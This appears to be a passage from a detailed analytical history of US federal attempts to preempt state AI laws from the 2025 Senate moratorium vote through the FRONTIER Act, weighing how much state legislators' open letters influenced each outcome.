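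Some conservatives attacked it as well. The activist Mike Davis and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon told Bannon's audience that the text had a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Davis had urged viewers to call their senators and said he had advised Trump by text to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Among conservative groups, the Heritage Foundation opposed the moratorium, while Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth supported it.

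Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June, less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had already filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn now joined Cantwell in offering another, amendment 2814, whose only instruction was "Strike section 40012."

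### The vote on amendment 2814

The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of quick votes on amendments near the end of work on a reconciliation bill. Republican leaders wanted both chambers to finish by 4 July. Cruz introduced the compromise amendment and then withdrew it. He said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests" and named China, Democratic politicians and left-wing groups among its opponents.

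Cruz then proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. He explained that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, in record vote 363, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. The Congressional Record dates the vote 30 June because the sitting had begun that day.

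The margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Cruz had offered to accept her amendment, voting to keep the provision could achieve nothing. Cruz voted to strike it, as did Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had publicly argued that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". Republicans were still voting together when their leaders wanted to win. The votes immediately before and after, on drug prices and on tax credits for solar and wind power, both split 47 to 53 along party lines.

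A better guide is the count from a few days earlier, when opponents had roughly the 51 votes they needed. They may have had slightly more, since Inside Privacy names the Maine Republican Susan Collins among the senators who offered the successful amendment. Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily is therefore doubtful, though the compromise could have passed. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had good reason to celebrate a landslide, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

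Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. He opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election. He did not speak in the short debate on the amendment, so it is unclear whether he supported the moratorium or voted no for another reason.

Removing the provision also made the rest of the bill easier to pass. Republican leaders had almost no votes to spare, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservative Republicans had been uncomfortable voting for a bill that contained the provision. The Senate passed the bill later on 1 July by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day.

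### The letter's part in the result

The best evidence from a Republican senator is what Blackburn said just before the vote. She regretted that there was no compromise to "protect our Governors, our legislators, State legislators, our attorneys general" and the House members who had "expressed concern over this language". She also made one of the letter's main arguments, that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on technology while the states had acted.

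Her remarks show that state legislators' opposition helped her case, but they don't show that the letter changed her mind. She did not mention the letter, and by then she could have been thinking of NCSL or Bo Watson, the Tennessee state senator who took part in ARI's press conference. Her examples of Congress's failures came from her own work, including the NO FAKES Act, a bill she had championed against unauthorised digital copies of people.

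On 25 June, Cantwell's staff included "260 State Lawmakers" in a list of the moratorium's opponents, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* they quoted the letter's passage on laws that states had already enacted. Cantwell already opposed the moratorium, so this shows only that she thought the letter might persuade others. Her statement after the vote cited the 17 governors and 40 attorneys general but not the 260 legislators.

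Advocates gave the legislators more prominence. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* counted them among the signs that the debate had turned, and Venzke's letter cited state legislators alongside governors and attorneys general. Both organisations were campaigning against the moratorium and wanted the opposition to look as broad as possible, so accounts by outsiders are stronger evidence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, singled out the letter in its report of the vote, and lawyers writing for Inside Privacy listed "state legislators from all 50 states" among the opponents. But neither source shows that the letter influenced any senator.

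The timing suggests that the letter had limited effect on its own. Nearly four weeks after receiving it, Blackburn was still willing to accept a five-year moratorium. She seems to have changed her mind because of the reaction to the "disproportionate burden" wording, which did not exist when the legislators wrote. That reaction came from child-safety groups, musicians, unions, conservative activists and NCSL.

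The Associated Press account of the defeat puts most weight on the campaign by conservatives, including governors, think tanks, Davis and Republican state lawmakers. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies was the deciding factor. Trump's role is harder to judge. Cruz said Trump had approved the compromise in a private conversation, but after the vote the White House said only that the president fully supported the Senate's bill. If Trump had publicly insisted on the moratorium, Republican senators would have found it harder to abandon.

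The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rest of its organisers' campaign. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction were circulating a petition that had more than 60,000 signatures by 23 June, and ARI said it had helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. The letter's most plausible contribution was to put 130 Republican state legislators on record against a provision in Trump's main bill some weeks before the party's governors wrote to the Senate. This probably made it easier for other Republicans to object without seeming disloyal, though the Republican attorneys general who had signed the letter of 16 May share the credit.

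## Later letters and federal attempts, July 2025 to December 2026

After the Senate voted to remove the moratorium from one bill, its supporters soon looked for other ways to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed, in its AI Action Plan, to withdraw broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws, but it had not done so by November. Three larger attempts followed: an addition to a defence bill, an executive order backed by direct pressure on states, and a bipartisan draft bill in the House. State legislators responded to each with a letter, and ARI published all three.

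### The defence bill, November 2025

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and members often attach measures that have little to do with defence because they treat it as a bill that must pass. On 17 November Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were seeking support for using the NDAA to ban enforcement of state AI laws. Trump backed the idea the next day, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that the leaders had not yet released the details.

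The legislators sent their second letter on Monday 24 November, with at least 280 signers from 43 states. ARI's press release, MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, gives two totals. The headline has 290, but the party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280, which is also the number in the release's web address. ARI probably counted the signers by party when there were 280 and didn't update the breakdown as more names came in.

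They reused much of the first letter, including most of its examples of harm. Its arguments still applied because Scalise was also proposing to stop enforcement of state AI laws without a federal replacement.

On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. This was only eight days after the legislators' letter, but many others had also objected. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter of 26 November urging congressional leaders to keep a moratorium out of the NDAA. The AI news site Transformer credited the defeat to a coalition ranging from child-safety groups and Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders, and did not mention state legislators. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat mainly to Scalise's failure, like Cruz's before him, to offer a meaningful federal standard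 in exchange.

The attempt failed despite Trump's open support. But a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked the provision even if every Republican had followed Trump. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if he had insisted on the moratorium in June.

### Executive Order 14365 and the letter of March 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found objectionable. He also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House said it would leave alone laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. California was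 the most exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. To stop enforcement of a state law, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. Showing that the law burdens AI companies would not be enough by itself.

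The threat to grants probably worried states more, but it had a legal weakness too. Congress controls federal spending, so the administration can generally impose only conditions that Congress has authorised. The Senate had removed such a condition from the budget bill five months earlier, and a state could have cited that in court.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, still argued in November 2026 that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is largely right about the order, although an agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation if Congress has authorized it to. The order could also have deterred legislatures without changing any law, but it doesn't seem to have done so on a large scale, because state legislators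 introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

The White House also put pressure on individual states. News reports in February 2026 said it had opposed an AI safety bill in Utah and a Florida bill, backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, to limit minors' use of AI. On 3 March, 51 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump about this pressure, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They praised his AI policy, called state legislation "fully consistent with conservative principles", and asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws, "including those advanced by Republican legislatures".

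Thirteen of the signers came from Ohio, two from Utah and none from Florida. So the letter was mostly a protest on behalf of other states, perhaps because legislators in Utah and Florida were more wary of confronting the White House over their own bills. It is unclear whether the letter had any effect. By mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, but it still wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws.

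### The case for a temporary pause

By then many supporters of preemption were asking for less than they had in 2025. On 28 January 2026 a coalition of organisations wrote to Congress to support "targeted" and temporary preemption of certain AI-specific state laws. The R Street Institute, the think tank where Adam Thierer had proposed the original moratorium, published the letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

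Like the Chamber of Commerce's coalition in 2025, this one argued that a few states could end up setting national standards. It said this weakens democratic accountability, since one state's legislators would make rules for people who never elected them. It also argued that differing rules raise prices, and that small firms have more trouble absorbing the cost than large ones.

As in 2025, the point about national standards is strongest for rules on how companies build their models. The cost argument is less convincing for those rules because the coalition gave no figures, and the safety laws that California and New York passed in 2025 apply to developers of large, advanced models, which few startups build. The coalition also did not say how long the pause should last or what would happen if Congress failed to use it.

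### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had defended the original moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The ban would have expired after three years. States could still have regulated what happens after a company deploys a model, and enforced generally applicable laws.

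This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A law requiring a hospital to disclose AI-written messages, for instance, would probably have survived because it concerns the use of AI. A California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would not have survived, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document also said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, though the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

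Unlike the moratorium, GAAIA contained federal rules. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The draft defined these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

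Brad Carson of ARI objected that the draft would turn existing minimum standards into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. The Institute for Law and AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The letter of June 2026

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose GAAIA's preemption clause. According to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, the letter's leaders were Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican whose name came first on the March letter.

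Moore's role as a leader brought the dispute to Trahan's own state. ARI was already running advertisements and collecting voter petitions there, and a coalition of Massachusetts advocacy groups sent Trahan its own letter the next day, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Some signers were defending their own legislation. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes had sponsored New York's safety law, and Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored the Illinois bill, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, who had been gathering names against the moratorium in May 2025, also signed.

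The signers kept two of the main arguments from 2025: that states are laboratories of democracy, and that Congress should not repeat its mistakes over social media. They updated their list of harms to include chatbots that recommend self-harm and data centres that strain the electricity grid.

They also claimed that GAAIA would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That would have been fair to say of the moratorium, but it was an overstatement about GAAIA, which included a framework for the largest developers. The claim was partly right because the preemption covered the development of *any* model. GAAIA could have overridden a state rule about how a smaller company trains a hiring tool, with no federal rule to replace it.

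The chatbot example was weaker, since GAAIA left states free to regulate deployed products. The signers answered that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to preempt. This worry was reasonable, because a company may need to retrain a model to comply with a rule about what its chatbot says to children, and could then argue that the rule regulates development. The exemption for deployed models would have made that argument hard to win, but a state would still have had to defend the case.

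### Comparing the three letters to Congress

| Date | Target | Signers | Party split | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the reconciliation bill | 260 | 130 R, 129 D, 1 I | 50 | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| 24 November 2025 | Preemption in the NDAA | At least 280 | 176 D, 103 R, 1 I | 43 | Scalise dropped it on 2 December |
| 16 June 2026 | Three-year preemption in GAAIA | 203 | 104 D, 98 R, 1 I | 42 | Sponsors narrowed it in July |

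The total number of signatories rose and then fell, but the number of Republicans and the number of states fell both times. Trump's public support for preemption from November 2025 may have discouraged some Republicans from signing. GAAIA was also a milder proposal with a Democratic co-author, so some legislators who had opposed a blanket ban may have found it acceptable.

But the numbers alone don't show that opposition to preemption was falling. StateScoop reported that only 51 people signed both the first letter and the June 2026 one, including Brandon Guffey and Liz Larson, who had led the first. So about three quarters of the 2026 signers had not signed the first letter, and the two letters together had roughly 410 different signers.

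Legislators who did not sign a later letter had not necessarily come to support preemption. Of the 51 Republicans who wrote to Trump in March 2026, 32 did not sign the letter against GAAIA three months later. The totals also depend heavily on recruitment. Of the 203 signers in June 2026, 28 were from Vermont and none were from Texas or Florida.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked part of GAAIA, which they never introduced in its original form. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic risks it addresses, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

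The *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office attributes the change to seven weeks of feedback, particularly from the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed GAAIA but supported the new bill. State legislators may have contributed to the pressure, but the effect of their letter is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign.

The legislators had also asked Congress to reject the preemption, not narrow it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would still have displaced the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Some of the bill's supporters wanted further changes too. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, thought state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. The House referred the bill to two committees, and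 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of September.

On 16 September ARI and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for a strong federal "floor" that would let states add stricter rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Their letter also cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents as a reason for binding federal standards. NCSL had called for the same division of powers in August 2024.

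Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. By 4 December it was one of three serious proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The others were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues wrote that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and called this change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

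The shift may not last. Obernolte, who had co-led the July bill, did not sponsor Trahan's revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer and the MONITOR Act had none. Republican support had probably depended in part on preemption, and a future bill may need that support to get 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

None of the three proposals had become law, so the state laws remained in force. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
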